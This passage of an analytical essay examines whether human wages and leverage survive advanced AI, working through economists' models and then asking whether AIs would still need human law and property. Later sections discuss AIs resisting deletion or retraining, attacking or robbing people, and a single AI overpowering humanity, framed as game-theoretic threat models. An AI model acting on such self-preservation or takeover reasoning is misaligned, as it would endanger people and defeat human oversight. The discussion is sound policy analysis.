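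Engines small enough for cars and tractors ended this. According to USDA's *Livestock and Livestock Products*, American farms had over 25 million horses and mules in 1920 but under 3 million by 1959, a drop of almost 90%. The decline got faster as tractors improved. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba 1959) reports a fall of 44% from 1920 to 1940, 46% from 1940 to 1950, and 57% from 1950 to 1958.

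Horses never lost their comparative advantage. Early tractors could plough but couldn't weed between rows of growing crops, and horses kept the light, occasional jobs longest. In 1956 they still did 12% of the planting, by area, on farms that used corn and cotton planters. But about two-thirds of the farms that still worked their horses or mules used them on fewer than ten days that year, and the remaining work was far too little to support 25 million animals.

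The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but this didn't save horses, because a horse also needed a stable, a vet and some of the farmer's time. Smith gives a similar explanation for cities, where land for stables and people's time became too valuable. Horses are an imperfect comparison in one respect, because advanced AI could make housing and medical care cheaper as well as food. The cost of people's upkeep might then fall along with their wages.

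Most of the horses that disappeared from farms did not go to the glue factory, though writers on AI often say they did. In 1940, federally inspected plants slaughtered only 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms, according to Csorba's figures. The share rose to almost half by 1956, and most of the meat went into cat and dog food. Many farmers kept their old animals out of affection, and the population must have shrunk largely because breeders stopped replacing those that died. So a population can collapse without mass killing once nobody has an economic reason to raise more of it.

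### Why people might do better

Unlike horses, people can own property. Suppose the cook owns twice as much land and energy as she needs to live. If machines can use the other half, she can rent it out for up to 300 designs an hour, 30 times the most she could earn by cooking. The same scarcity of land and energy that would ruin a tenant would make her rich. So secure property could protect people even if their work became almost worthless, but only those who had some property or received a share of what others earned from theirs.

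People can also vote, and Smith expects most governments to limit AI's use of energy, or to tax its owners, before letting voters starve. Newman points out that this differs from the original argument that economics would keep people in work, because it relies on politics to protect them. The new argument could still be a good one, but it makes people's safety depend on whether governments can still control AI and its owners.

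The economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok gives the fullest defence of lasting human work in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (2025). He argues that workers have received 50–60% of national income for at least 200 years, even though machines took over almost everything people did in 1800. He adds that less skilled workers prospered while competing with a growing number of people who were better at everything. The second comparison is weaker than it looks because those competitors were human. They had to eat, they spent their wages on other people's work, and each took about twenty years to raise, whereas a company can start another copy of an AI in minutes.

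A month later, *What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) replied to the horse analogy. Tabarrok denies the premise that human work will be worth less than the resources people use. His first reason is that AI won't be a *perfect substitute* for people, meaning it won't be better by the same factor at every task. The machine in the cooking example would be a perfect substitute if it could cook 500 meals an hour, because it would then be 100 times as good as the person at both tasks. Neither would have a comparative advantage, so they would gain nothing from trade.

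As evidence, Tabarrok cites the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily employers switch between two kinds of worker. An elasticity of 2 means that when one group's relative wage rises 1%, employers use about 2% less of that group relative to the other. For perfect substitutes, the elasticity is infinite. Studies of more and less educated workers estimate it at just under 2, and Tabarrok argues that people differ from AI much more than they differ from each other.

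The pessimists' case doesn't need perfect substitution, although *You are not a horse* likewise objects that this assumption is "doing all the work" in it. The machine that cooks only 50 meals an hour is an imperfect substitute for the cook, and her work is still worth just a thirtieth of her upkeep. Tabarrok thinks horses and engines were close to perfect substitutes. One of his readers disputes this, noting that engines replaced horses even though horses can find their own food, heal and reproduce.

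Tabarrok knows that imperfect substitution isn't enough, because people could produce more and still earn less if AI made their products cheap enough. So he adds that people, unlike horses, can use new technology such as tractors. Better kitchen equipment might raise the cook's output from 5 meals an hour to 50, making her hour worth a full machine-hour. But she would need to make 150 meals an hour to cover upkeep worth three machine-hours, and if the equipment also made the machine ten times as fast, she would be no better off relative to it.

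He also expects people to move on to new tasks, as they have before. When AI can do a graduate student's research, former students might run laboratories staffed by AIs. But this assumes that AIs won't be better than people at running laboratories, and the argument he is answering assumes they will be.

His most promising point is that people are the customers, whereas horses had no say in how anyone spent the money that tractors saved. If people own the AIs, they can spend their new wealth on other people's work, much as internet users save time with Google and spend their money on restaurants and health care. Susskind gives the example of chess, which has become very popular because audiences want to watch people, even though computers play far better. Horse racing and pony rides survived for similar reasons, though they employ far fewer horses than farms once did. But people's tastes extend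 beyond such entertainment, and a very rich society might pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment, as Smith imagines, or hire many human waiters.

Tabarrok doesn't call any of this certain. He worries that costly robots might replace workers without adding much to economic growth, and that most of people's spending might go to AI-made status goods in virtual worlds. He and Smith both assume that people will own the AIs, though Smith worries that AI might one day demand to own its means of production. If AIs owned the machines, they would receive the earnings and might not want to buy anything from people.

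## What people would earn if computers could do every job

Comparative advantage leaves the cook's pay anywhere between 1 and 10 designs an hour. To narrow it down, an economist has to say how much compute exists and how much of it would replace her. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, does this for an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute. In his model, people on average earn more than they would in a world without AI, yet their share of total income shrinks towards zero. (Restrepo, an economist at Yale, also sits on an advisory council for the AI company Anthropic.)

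### Work done by people or by compute

In the model, people and computers can both do any given kind of work, and their contributions add up:

work done = people + compute ÷ *α*,

where *α* is the compute needed to replace one person at that work. If *α* is 10 for nursing, 50 units of compute do as much nursing as five nurses. Before AGI, *α* is infinite for some kinds of work, because no amount of compute would be enough. Restrepo assumes that every *α* eventually becomes finite and that total compute keeps growing without limit.

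This includes manual work. Restrepo assumes that computers can control whatever machines a job requires, and counts energy as part of compute where necessary. So Restrepo assumes we already have the capable robots that Lee thinks may be decades away.

Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck* work has to expand for the economy to keep growing. If it doesn't, its price rises without limit. His examples include feeding people, producing energy and maintaining infrastructure. *Supplementary* work can stay the same size while everything else grows, without becoming extremely expensive. He says this might include crafts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics.

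Computers end up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work, because the limited number of people would hold back growth if any kind were left entirely to them. If machines only designed and people only cooked, designs would pile up while the number of meals stayed the same, so some machines have to cook. Comparative advantage therefore doesn't lead AI to specialise in some bottleneck work and leave the rest to people. Supplementary work may stay entirely human, because automating it isn't worth the compute.

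### Why the wage has a ceiling

In a hypothetical village, a basket of goods and services takes one day of farm work and one day of nursing. Without computers, six of the village's twelve people work on the farm and six work in the clinic. They produce six baskets a day, or half a basket each.

Now suppose the village gets 1,200 units of compute, and that replacing a farmhand takes 2 units and replacing a nurse takes 10. Each basket costs 12 units, so the computers could produce 100 baskets a day by themselves. The people should all become nurses, because each of them saves 10 units of compute there and only 2 on the farm. They free 120 units, enough for 10 more baskets:

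output = (compute + 10 × people) ÷ 12 = 110 baskets.

Before AGI, output might depend on compute multiplied by labour, so an economy without people would produce nothing. After AGI, their contributions are added, so the village would still produce 100 baskets if everyone left. Restrepo proves that output becomes additive in this way in any economy with *constant returns to scale*, where doubling every input doubles output. Supplementary work that only people do also adds to output, but the amount it adds doesn't grow with compute.

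Each nurse adds 10/12 of a basket, or about 0.83, so in a competitive market that is a nurse's wage. Nobody would pay more, because 10 units of compute cost the same and do the same work. The general rule is

wage ≤ price of compute × compute needed to replace the worker.

The ceiling depends on whichever work a person can do that takes the most compute to automate. People who compete with computers at that work earn exactly the ceiling. People whose supplementary work nobody has automated earn less, since an employer who had to pay more than the ceiling would automate the work.

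To put rough numbers on the wage ceiling, Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ at the low precision that much AI work uses, so replacing a whole brain would take 5 to 500 of them. If an H100 rented for $2 an hour, the ceiling would be $10 to $1,000 an hour. It would be lower for a job that needed only part of what a brain does, and higher for manual work, which would add the cost of a robot.

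### Higher wages and a vanishing share

In the village, pay rises from half a basket to 0.83. Restrepo argues that AGI can't push average wages below what people would earn without AI, because they could always set up an AI-free zone and produce what they used to. If all twelve villagers did this, they would make 6 baskets, but the rest of the economy would lose 10. A competitive economy already arranges work to produce as much as possible, so moving people into the zone can't raise total output. Their work must therefore be worth at least as much outside the zone as inside it.

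Some people can lose much of their income even when the average stays the same. Suppose six of the villagers can only farm and six can only nurse. The farmhands now earn 2/12 (0.17) of a basket each, and the nurses still earn 0.83. The average is half a basket, as before, but if everyone used to share equally, the farmhands have lost two-thirds of their income.

How suddenly such losses arrive depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, computers first take over the tasks that need the least of it, and workers move gradually to others. If compute is plentiful but the software is missing, people who do the last unautomated tasks can earn a large premium, then lose it as soon as the software arrives. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, compares this to the current data centre boom. Construction workers on data centre sites earn about $81,800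 a year on average, roughly 32% more than those on other sites, and some electricians earn $260,000.

While wages stay at the ceiling, output keeps growing. If the village's compute grows tenfold, to 12,000 units, its output rises from 110 baskets to 1,010. The nurses still earn 0.83 of a basket each, so labour's share of income falls from 9% to 1%. In general, that share can't exceed

human compute ÷ (total compute + human compute),

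where human compute is the amount needed to replace everyone. For 8 billion people at 10¹⁶ operations per second each, that is 8 × 10²⁵. Labour's share then falls below 1% once total compute passes about 8 × 10²⁷.

The world has far less AI compute than that. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the largest AI data centres had the capacity of about 12 million H100s in July 2026, roughly 27% of the world's AI compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million H100s, or 9 × 10²² operations per second. At 10¹⁶ operations per second per brain, all of it could replace about 9 million people. Labour's share would fall below 1% only after AI compute had grown about 90,000-fold.

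A 90,000-fold increase wouldn't take very long at recent rates. Luke Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, the increase would take nearly ten years. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that quarterly chip sales have recently grown 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate it would take about twelve and a half. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁸ operations per second, the increase needed would take another four or five years. The starting point is also uncertain, because Liang's 12 million includes data centres still under construction. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at just over 15 million in January, but starting from there would add only about a year.

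These are dates for when there would be enough compute, not forecasts of when pay will collapse as a share of income. Labour still receives over half of income because people do bottleneck work that computers can't, however many chips there are. (Lichtenberg's article gives 10¹⁸ as the total for all human brains combined. By that measure people would already be a rounding error, but Restrepo's figure is for one brain.)

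Pay can also rise while labour's share of income shrinks. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that labour's falling share accounted for 16% of the growth in real American wages between 1954 and 2019. They calculate that labour's share was still above the level that would make wages highest in all twelve rich countries they studied. In Restrepo's model, wages can rise after AGI too if computers do scientific research. For example, if compute grows 10% a year and new ideas get harder to find at a moderate rate, his formulas can give annual growth of 5% in technology and 15% in output. Wages grow with technology, so they double about every 14 years even as labour's share goes to zero.

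### A fall from today's wages

Restrepo's guarantee compares wages after AGI with wages in an economy that has no automation. In *Discussion*, their published comments on the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that today's economy is already partly automated. Partial automation has raised many workers' pay, and full automation could take away some of that gain.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy made of many small tasks. People can do all of them, and machines can do some. Automating the first tasks raises wages because people concentrate on the remaining tasks, where they are scarce. But eventually so few tasks are left that people crowd into them. Some then go back to tasks that machines also do, and from then on everyone earns only what a machine earns.

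The turning point depends on how much machinery there is. If *K* is the amount of machinery and *L* the amount of labour, measured so that one unit of either does the same work, people lose their scarcity when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches

*K* ÷ (*K* + *L*).

If there is ten times as much machinery as labour, neither is scarcer than the other when machines do 10/11 of tasks, or about 91%, because the machines are then spread over ten times as many tasks as the people. Wages start falling before then. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85%.

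Building more machines postpones the turning point. With a hundred times as much machinery as labour, it comes when about 99% of tasks are automated. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation, and in Korinek and Suh's simulations they can collapse before machines can do everything. When full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, a burst of automation leaves some hard tasks that machines take much longer to master. Wages also collapse in that case, but they start rising again after about nine years, once there is enough machinery to make labour scarce by comparison.

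If machines can do every task, further investment no longer raises wages. Wages collapse from their peak to what they would have been without automation, so the model is still consistent with Restrepo's guarantee.

### Compute that may not keep growing

Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. Thompson and colleagues point out that somebody has to pay for it, and that chips no longer improve as quickly as they once did. The performance of ordinary microprocessors rose 52% a year between 1994 and 2003, but only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. AI chips have kept improving for longer, although they face the same physical limits. If chips stopped providing more computing power for the same money, doubling the world's compute would mean spending twice as much on it.

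Expensive compute keeps people in work, because employers can pay them more before automation becomes cheaper. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do, such as inspecting goods. It estimated that hiring people for some of this work would still make sense for decades, even if the cost of automating it halved every year.

If compute doubled every two years, the 90,000-fold increase would take about 33 years instead of ten. The delay would matter a great deal to people working now, but labour's share would still eventually fall below 1% unless compute stopped growing.

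### Adding land to the model

The objection about scarce materials weakens the guarantee more. The guarantee relies on constant returns to compute and labour alone, which requires that nothing else runs short. But a larger economy may also need more rare earth minerals, space and energy, and Thompson and colleagues note that AI would have to find substitutes for those as well as for workers. Restrepo concedes that his argument for higher wages fails in this case, because people in a zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for land and other resources.

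Matthew Barnett had made this the centre of an argument about wages in an essay for Epoch AI in January 2025. He counts AGIs as additional workers and gives the economy an input that nobody can make more of. With illustrative numbers for the exponents, his formula is

output = *A* · *L*^0.5 · *K*^0.3 · *W*^0.2,

where *A* is productivity, *L* is the number of workers (human or AI), *K* is machinery and buildings, and *W* is land. The wage is the extra output from one more worker, which is the derivative of output with respect to *L*:

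wage = 0.5 · *A* · *L*^−0.5 · *K*^0.3 · *W*^0.2.

If *L* and *K* both grow 1,000-fold while *A* and *W* stay the same, the wage is multiplied by 1,000^(−0.5 + 0.3) = 1,000^−0.2, or about 0.25. People would lose about three-quarters of their pay, even though the economy would produce about 251 times as much. The table compares this with other cases.

| What changes | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| Workers grow 1,000-fold | 32 times | 3% of before |
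| Workers and machinery grow 1,000-fold | 251 times | 25% of before |
| Workers, machinery and land all grow 1,000-fold | 1,000 times | Unchanged |
| Workers and machinery grow 1,000-fold, productivity quadruples | 1,000 times | Unchanged |

Barnett thinks something like the outcome in the first row could happen soon after AGI, because companies can add chips faster than they can build railways and factories. But AGIs would also help with construction and research, so he finds it plausible that wages will hold up or even rise for many years. If the economy took ten years to grow 1,000-fold, productivity would have to rise about 15% a year to keep wages where they were. That is far faster than any rich country has sustained, but none has had AGI to do research.

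In the long run, Barnett expects productivity to reach physical limits. Even 1% growth a year would multiply it by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, every additional AI worker makes land scarcer and lowers wages.

For most of history, population growth pushed wages down to subsistence, the lowest wage on which a person can stay alive. Wages couldn't stay below that level for long, because workers starved and the shortage of labor pushed wages back up. AGI would remove this floor if it could do the same work with less energy and land than a person needs. Owners would keep adding AI workers even after wages had fallen too low to feed a human.

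Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence by 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125. He doesn't derive either number from the formula. He is still broadly optimistic about how people will live, since they could have income from investments, welfare payments or charity.

Restrepo's answer to the problem of scarce resources also depends on what people own. He argues that wages and income from land combined would still rise. In the example with 1,000 times as many workers, wages fall by three-quarters and rents rise to 251 times their old level. A population that owned all the land would therefore have about 72 times as much combined income from wages and land. A tenant would earn a quarter of the old wage and pay 251 times the old rent.

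### When full automation lowers wages

The economist Philip Trammell argues, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that people often predict lower wages without noticing what their prediction assumes. They ask why anyone would hire a person if a robot can do the same work for the price of a kilowatt-hour. Trammell replies that if a kilowatt-hour can do a day's work, it becomes very valuable, and power companies can charge a lot for it. Cheap robots in a single trade do push down pay in that trade, but extending the argument to the whole economy also requires *decreasing returns to scale*, meaning that doubling all the people and machines less than doubles output.

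The table applies three of Trammell's formulas to an economy with one unit of labour. Machinery grows from 100 units to 10,000, and people don't become any more productive by themselves.

| Assumption | Output | Wage with 100 units | Wage with 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines are perfect substitutes, constant returns | *K* + *L* | 1 | 1 |
| Machines still complement people a little, constant returns | (√*K* + √*L*)² | 11 | 101 |
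| Machines are perfect substitutes, decreasing returns | √(*K* + *L*) | 0.05 | 0.005 |

In the middle row, pay rises ninefold even though machines could produce almost everything alone and labour's share falls from 9% to 1%. Wages reliably fall only in the last row, which is Barnett's case.

Trammell's post wasn't a reply to Barnett, but a commenter who appears to be Barnett responded that the two agree about the conditions. They disagree about emphasis, and perhaps about how likely the conditions are. Trammell points out that natural resources earn only a small share of income today, which suggests that decreasing returns are weak. If the exponent on land in Barnett's formula were 0.05 instead of 0.2, a 1,000-fold expansion would cut wages by 29% instead of 75%. But Trammell applies this only to an economy not too different from today's. Land might be much harder to do without in an economy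 1,000 times as large, and then land's share of income would rise.

He also finds that wages can fall without any shortage of land. People are productive partly because they have tractors, offices and hospitals to work with. If investors can earn more from factories that run without people, they will put their money there, and human workers will have worse equipment. In a simple version of his formula, where tools and labour matter equally, doubling the productivity of fully automatic factories halves wages. Improvements in the tools people use can offset this if they come quickly enough.

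That is a problem for Restrepo's zone without AI, because the people in it would also need equipment and would have to pay as much for it as the automatic factories' suppliers could get outside the zone. The problem doesn't arise in his model because its only inputs are compute and labour.

Trammell criticizes Korinek and Suh more strongly. He calls their calculation of where wages would settle "misguided" because the result depends on how they model the move from today's economy to one in which machines can replace people entirely. An equally reasonable way of modeling that move gives a different wage, and Trammell reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for the one they chose. So the 85% drop isn't a forecast, but the idea that human labor can stop being scarce before machines do every task doesn't depend on that number.

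Economics gives only conditional support to the premise that human work is worth less than people's upkeep. Restrepo's model can't test the premise, because the people in it use no land or energy that a machine could have used. Barnett's model can, and in it the premise becomes true if the AI population keeps growing after productivity stops growing.

### Work that people want other people to do

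Other customers, like chess audiences, care who does the work. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle and achievement are much of what spectators pay to see. A faster robot wouldn't replace a sprinter, so it is hard to say how much compute would be needed to replace one.

Restrepo thinks enough compute could largely make up for the lack of a human touch. He imagines an AI therapist who knows the patient perfectly, never gets tired and is available at any hour, and asks whether the patient would still insist on a human. He also doubts that parents would refuse a better AI doctor for their sick child because it lacked "the human touch". His argument is persuasive for medicine but less so for sport.

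Society might also reserve some jobs for people, which Korinek and Suh call "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. If there were enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even after machines could do every job. But human judges might become hard to defend if AI judges were plainly fairer, and robot priests might become hard to tell from human ones. Reserving jobs for people also reduces output. In a simulation where a government slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible, the economy eventually gives up almost all of the output it could have had.

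The market for human-made services could be very large if people were rich. Suppose the economy becomes 100 times as big, people receive 5% of its income, and they spend a fifth of that on each other's work. Human workers would then earn as much as today's entire economy produces. If people received only 0.05% of the income and still spent a fifth of it on each other's work, human workers would earn a hundredth as much.

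Demand for services that people want from other people depends on the customers having money from somewhere else. A town of musicians and waiters who sell only to each other can all have jobs, but the same money just circulates among them. They can't keep paying an outside landlord or power company unless they also sell something to outsiders or own something that earns an income. An AI that doesn't care whether a person played the music won't pay for a human performance, and it loses nothing if the musicians strike.

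### Being worth paying and being needed

The village example shows that workers can earn a wage and still have little leverage. With 1,200 units of compute, the villagers earn 10 of the 110 baskets, and the owners of the computers receive the other 100. If every nurse went on strike, the nurses would lose their whole income, but the computers would still produce 100 baskets for the owners.

This follows from the ceiling on wages. An employer who pays a nurse exactly what it costs to replace her has no reason to mind if she leaves. The twelve nurses' work still makes the village 10 baskets richer, but all of that value goes to the nurses themselves.

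Today's wages understate how much the economy depends on workers. Labour receives a little more than half of income, but far more than half of output would disappear if everyone stopped working. Restrepo writes that "in the AGI world, we would not be missed." In his model, if computers do some of every kind of work, labour's share of income equals the share of output that would be lost without workers, and both shrink as compute grows.

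A real strike would still give workers some leverage until the owners could replace them. The owners would have to move compute from other work to the clinic, and might have to buy robots, while patients waited. But the owners could shorten the wait by keeping spare machines, and this would cost less as machines became cheaper.

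## Whether AI would still need human law, property and government

An AI with machines for every job might still rely on people to uphold law, property and money. A data centre stands on land that other people agree not to enter. The company that owns it buys electricity with money that other people accept, and exists because a government registered it. People whose strikes no longer matter may therefore still have leverage, because they could withhold this cooperation. The argument that people lose all leverage assumes that AI wouldn't need it, and that premise gets much less attention than robots or wages.

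### Services and conventions

Institutions supply both services and conventions. A service is work, such as keeping records or guarding a gate, so a machine that can do the work can replace the people who do it. A convention works only while people follow it. A land registry involves both. Software could keep the register, but a title deed is useful because neighbours stay off the land and the police remove anyone who doesn't.

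| Institution | Work that machines could do | What people have to go along with |
|---|---|---|
| Title to land and equipment | Surveying, keeping the register | Staying off the land, leaving the equipment alone |
| Contracts | Drafting terms, checking deliveries | Keeping promises when breaking them would pay |
| Money | Keeping accounts | Handing over goods in exchange for it |
| Permits | Inspecting plants for danger | Letting a plant with a permit run |
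| Courts | Weighing evidence, deciding cases | Obeying the judgment |
| Physical security | Patrolling, watching, mending fences | Not attacking in the first place |

The middle column requires little beyond the premise that machines are capable, since an AI that can repair a power station can probably also keep a register. The right-hand column is harder for an AI to supply, because it depends on people complying, and no robot can do that for them. But an AI needs compliance only from people who could get in its way or who have something it wants.

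An AI that buys pumps from a factory in Ohio needs the factory to accept its dollars, and a bank that freezes its account can stop the delivery. An AI that makes its own pumps doesn't need money to get them. It might still use prices to ration compute among its own parts, but it could invent a currency for that. Similarly, a power station can run without a permit. The permit mainly protects it from a government that would otherwise close it, so if the government couldn't do that, the AI would lose nothing by building without one.

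An AI would spend less on guards if people respected its property. Suppose its supply chain has 50,000 sites, as in the earlier calculation, and each would need ten guard robots if people stopped respecting its fences. That makes 500,000 robots, about as many humanoids as the world's precision-gear makers could supply with gears in a year. If people obeyed the law, a locked gate might be enough at each site. So the AI would be better off with law-abiding neighbours, but it could manage without them by paying for guards, which would cost less as robots got cheaper.

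Courts and contracts matter most if there are several AIs with different goals. The AIs would need some way to settle disputes and hold each other to promises, but the judges wouldn't have to be human. Once an AI has stopped buying from people, their leverage comes mainly from being able to interfere with it, and that leverage is only as great as the damage they could do.

Current law does not protect AIs. As Salib and Goldstein explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, an AI system is property, and its owner may copy, alter or delete it with the backing of the police and courts. An AI that wanted a mine couldn't buy one in its own name, so it would have to work through a person or a company.

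### A law that AIs would also want

One hope is that AIs will keep human property safe because they need property law themselves. In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) asks readers to imagine having to move to another country. They would look for cheap goods, a use for their skills, and protection from theft and violence, and they wouldn't much care how the inhabitants answer surveys about values. He likens living among AIs far more capable than people to retiring abroad, since retired people have few skills to sell and mainly need their neighbours to respect what they own. If AIs keep the peace with people through the same law they use among themselves, Hanson expects people to live comfortably on their savings. His follow-up, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, adds that trade, contracts and treaties already keep the peace between people who look, talk and act differently.

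Law would protect people from AIs only if the AIs had a reason to include people in it. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to Hanson on LessWrong, suggests one by treating law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to rob a weak minority must then secretly recruit members who hold most of the group's power, and everyone they approach has a reason to report them. Even if the robbery succeeds, the robbers could be the next victims, because a group that has robbed one minority may rob another.

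Suppose 100 equally powerful AIs own one unit of wealth each, and people own five units between them. Robbing people would give each AI another 0.05 units. If the robbery also created a chance of more than about 5% that an AI would later be robbed of everything itself, it would expect to lose more than it gained by joining in. If people owned only half a unit between them, a chance of 0.5% would be enough to deter the AIs, so on this reasoning people are safer when they own less.

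The reasoning fails if every AI expects the robbery to stop with humans, because each then runs almost no risk of being next. The LessWrong reply therefore recommends blurring the line between humans and machines, with many kinds of robots, part-human machines, friendships and trade between the two groups, and one set of laws for all. It warns especially against separate laws for AIs.

The plot would also need no recruiting if the 100 AIs were copies of one system. Salib and Goldstein note that copies with identical goals, if they can coordinate, are best seen as a single decision-maker. A single AI that is stronger than everyone else combined doesn't need allies to form a majority. So Hanson's argument is much more convincing for a world of many different AIs that distrust each other than for a world run by one.

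Human sympathy may also explain some of the protection that law seems to provide. Most people wouldn't rob the elderly even if they could get away with it. The LessWrong reply considers groups that many people would happily rob, such as criminals and hated minorities. Its writer suspects that these groups usually fare much better than they would without law, but admits to not having looked into it extensively. Many of their members could also work or fight back, so they are a poor guide to how people who can do neither would fare.

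### Giving AIs something to lose

Salib and Goldstein want to give AIs a stake in the law before they are strong enough to ignore it. In their argument, an AI whose goals overlap 40% with those of the company that owns it is worth much less to the company than a replacement with 80% overlap, so the company will want to delete or retrain it. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to attack first. The result is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. The table shows illustrative payoffs, with the AI's first in each cell.

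| | People stay peaceful | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI stays peaceful | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| AI attacks | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If people stay peaceful, the AI gets 5 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If people attack, it gets 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. People face the same payoffs.

Now suppose that AIs can own property, make contracts and sue for damages, and that the resulting trade is worth another 4 to each side as long as both stay peaceful. Peace is then worth 7 to each side, so neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner. Attacking is still the best response to an attack, so each side has to trust the other. With these numbers, the AI should stay peaceful if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that people will. Salib and Goldstein think that granting these rights would help build trust by signaling that people intend to cooperate.

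Salib and Goldstein don't think a right to avoid deletion would work as well as property rights. It would benefit the AI but burden its owner, so the AI would expect people to withdraw it later. Threatening AIs with punishment wouldn't be enough either, since an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. If it owned property, a court could fine it. But Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs rights to privacy, self-improvement or unlimited copying, all of which could make AIs much more powerful before people noticed.

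With the same numbers, the proposal fails if trade is worth less than 2 to the AI, because the AI again does better by attacking a peaceful partner. An AI that would use fewer resources supplying everything itself than trading for it gets nothing from trade. Salib and Goldstein therefore exclude the most powerful AIs, which might also face no risk in attacking people. Like Smith, they also make an exception for an AI that is short of energy.

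They argue that an AI would fall under the first exception only if it were extremely powerful, able to win so quickly and easily that people couldn't even destroy their own farms and factories first. But that argument concerns how much damage people could do, and an AI could have no more reason to trade with people long before it became that strong. The case for property rights is therefore strongest during the transition, when AIs still have things to buy from people.

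The rights might also shorten the transition, because an AI with money could buy the mines and robots that would make it independent. Salib and Goldstein suggest that courts could stop recognising the property of any AI that uses its wealth to become more dangerous. That rule would be easy to apply to an AI that bought missiles, but a robot factory looks like an ordinary investment. Mohseni argues that if a law still binds an AI after people have lost their leverage, something other than people must be enforcing it. If the enforcer is another AI, people's safety depends on whether that AI cares about them.

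Henry Thompson argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that an AI might limit how much it takes from people even if no court could punish it. Taking too much would drive people away if they could flee to a rival AI. Even if they couldn't, a patient AI would gain by leaving them enough to keep producing. For example, if people make 100 tonnes of goods a year, an AI that takes everything and ruins them gets 100 tonnes once, while one that takes 40 tonnes a year has 120 after three years. People could also refuse to make more than they need unless the AI pays in advance, since it can't steal goods they haven't made yet.

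Thompson's argument assumes an AI that gives human welfare no weight, so it is a useful reply to anyone who thinks a powerful AI that is indifferent to people must cause disaster. But all three arguments about self-restraint require people to produce something the AI wants. In Thompson's example, an AI that makes paperclips wants people's zinc. If it has its own mining robots, it still wants the ore but doesn't need the miners, so it loses no future income by driving them out.

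### People who check and take the blame

AI may also need people to check its work and answer for its mistakes. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of having machines do tasks is falling sharply, while checking the results still takes scarce human time. They imagine doctors checking a machine's diagnoses and accepting liability for errors, instead of making the diagnoses themselves. They reply to Restrepo, whose model leaves out this work, that humans "will indeed be missed".

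They measure the cost of unchecked work with a formula:

diverted work = (1 − alignment) × (1 − share checked) × number of AI agents.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents whose alignment with what people want is 0.9, and its staff can check half of their work. The equivalent of 50 agents is then doing work nobody wanted. If the company expands to 10,000 agents but its staff can check only as much work as before, the checked share falls to 5% and the unwanted work rises to the equivalent of 950 agents, 19 times as much.

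Even so, Catalini and colleagues call the checkers' position fragile. People learn to spot errors by doing routine work when they are young, and AI is taking over that work. Catalini and colleagues cite a study that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Experienced checkers also train their own replacements, because every correction they make becomes data for the next system. Checkers would be better off if they all withheld their corrections, but each is paid now to supply them.

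Companies may not want their AI agents' work checked either, because a company that doesn't pay for the harm its agents cause saves money by skipping the checks. It could have one AI check another, but Catalini and colleagues warn that systems with the same blind spots will miss the same errors.

AI's users need people to check whether work matches what people wanted. But an AI with its own goals would have to check its robots' work against those goals, and people have no special talent for that.

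Liability is a convention that requires someone to sue who owns something a court can take. People and companies fill that role partly because AIs can't own anything. If AIs could own property, as Salib and Goldstein propose, they could pay for their own mistakes. The reform is meant to make people safer, but it might also take away one of their remaining jobs.

### When states stop needing taxpayers

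Institutions also rely on people, which may be much of the reason they serve human interests. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people deliberately keep economies and states serving those interests by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because firms and governments can't function without their work. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

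If AI did the work, most people would no longer get their spending money from wages, and companies would have less reason to make what those people want. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues add that losses in one area would spread to others, even if no AI plotted against anyone. Companies that profit from replacing people could spend some of that profit on changing laws and public opinion, which would let them replace more people.

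In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine extend their argument about lost returns to cover public services. For example, a government that gains nothing from educated workers has less reason to fund schools, even though parents may always want human teachers. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and they would see a similar reliance on AI taxes elsewhere as a sign of trouble.

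Oil states already live on such money, so they offer a partial test. In a 2001 study, the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports had more authoritarian governments, even after he allowed for other differences between them. The pattern held outside the Middle East and for other minerals, but not for other commodities.

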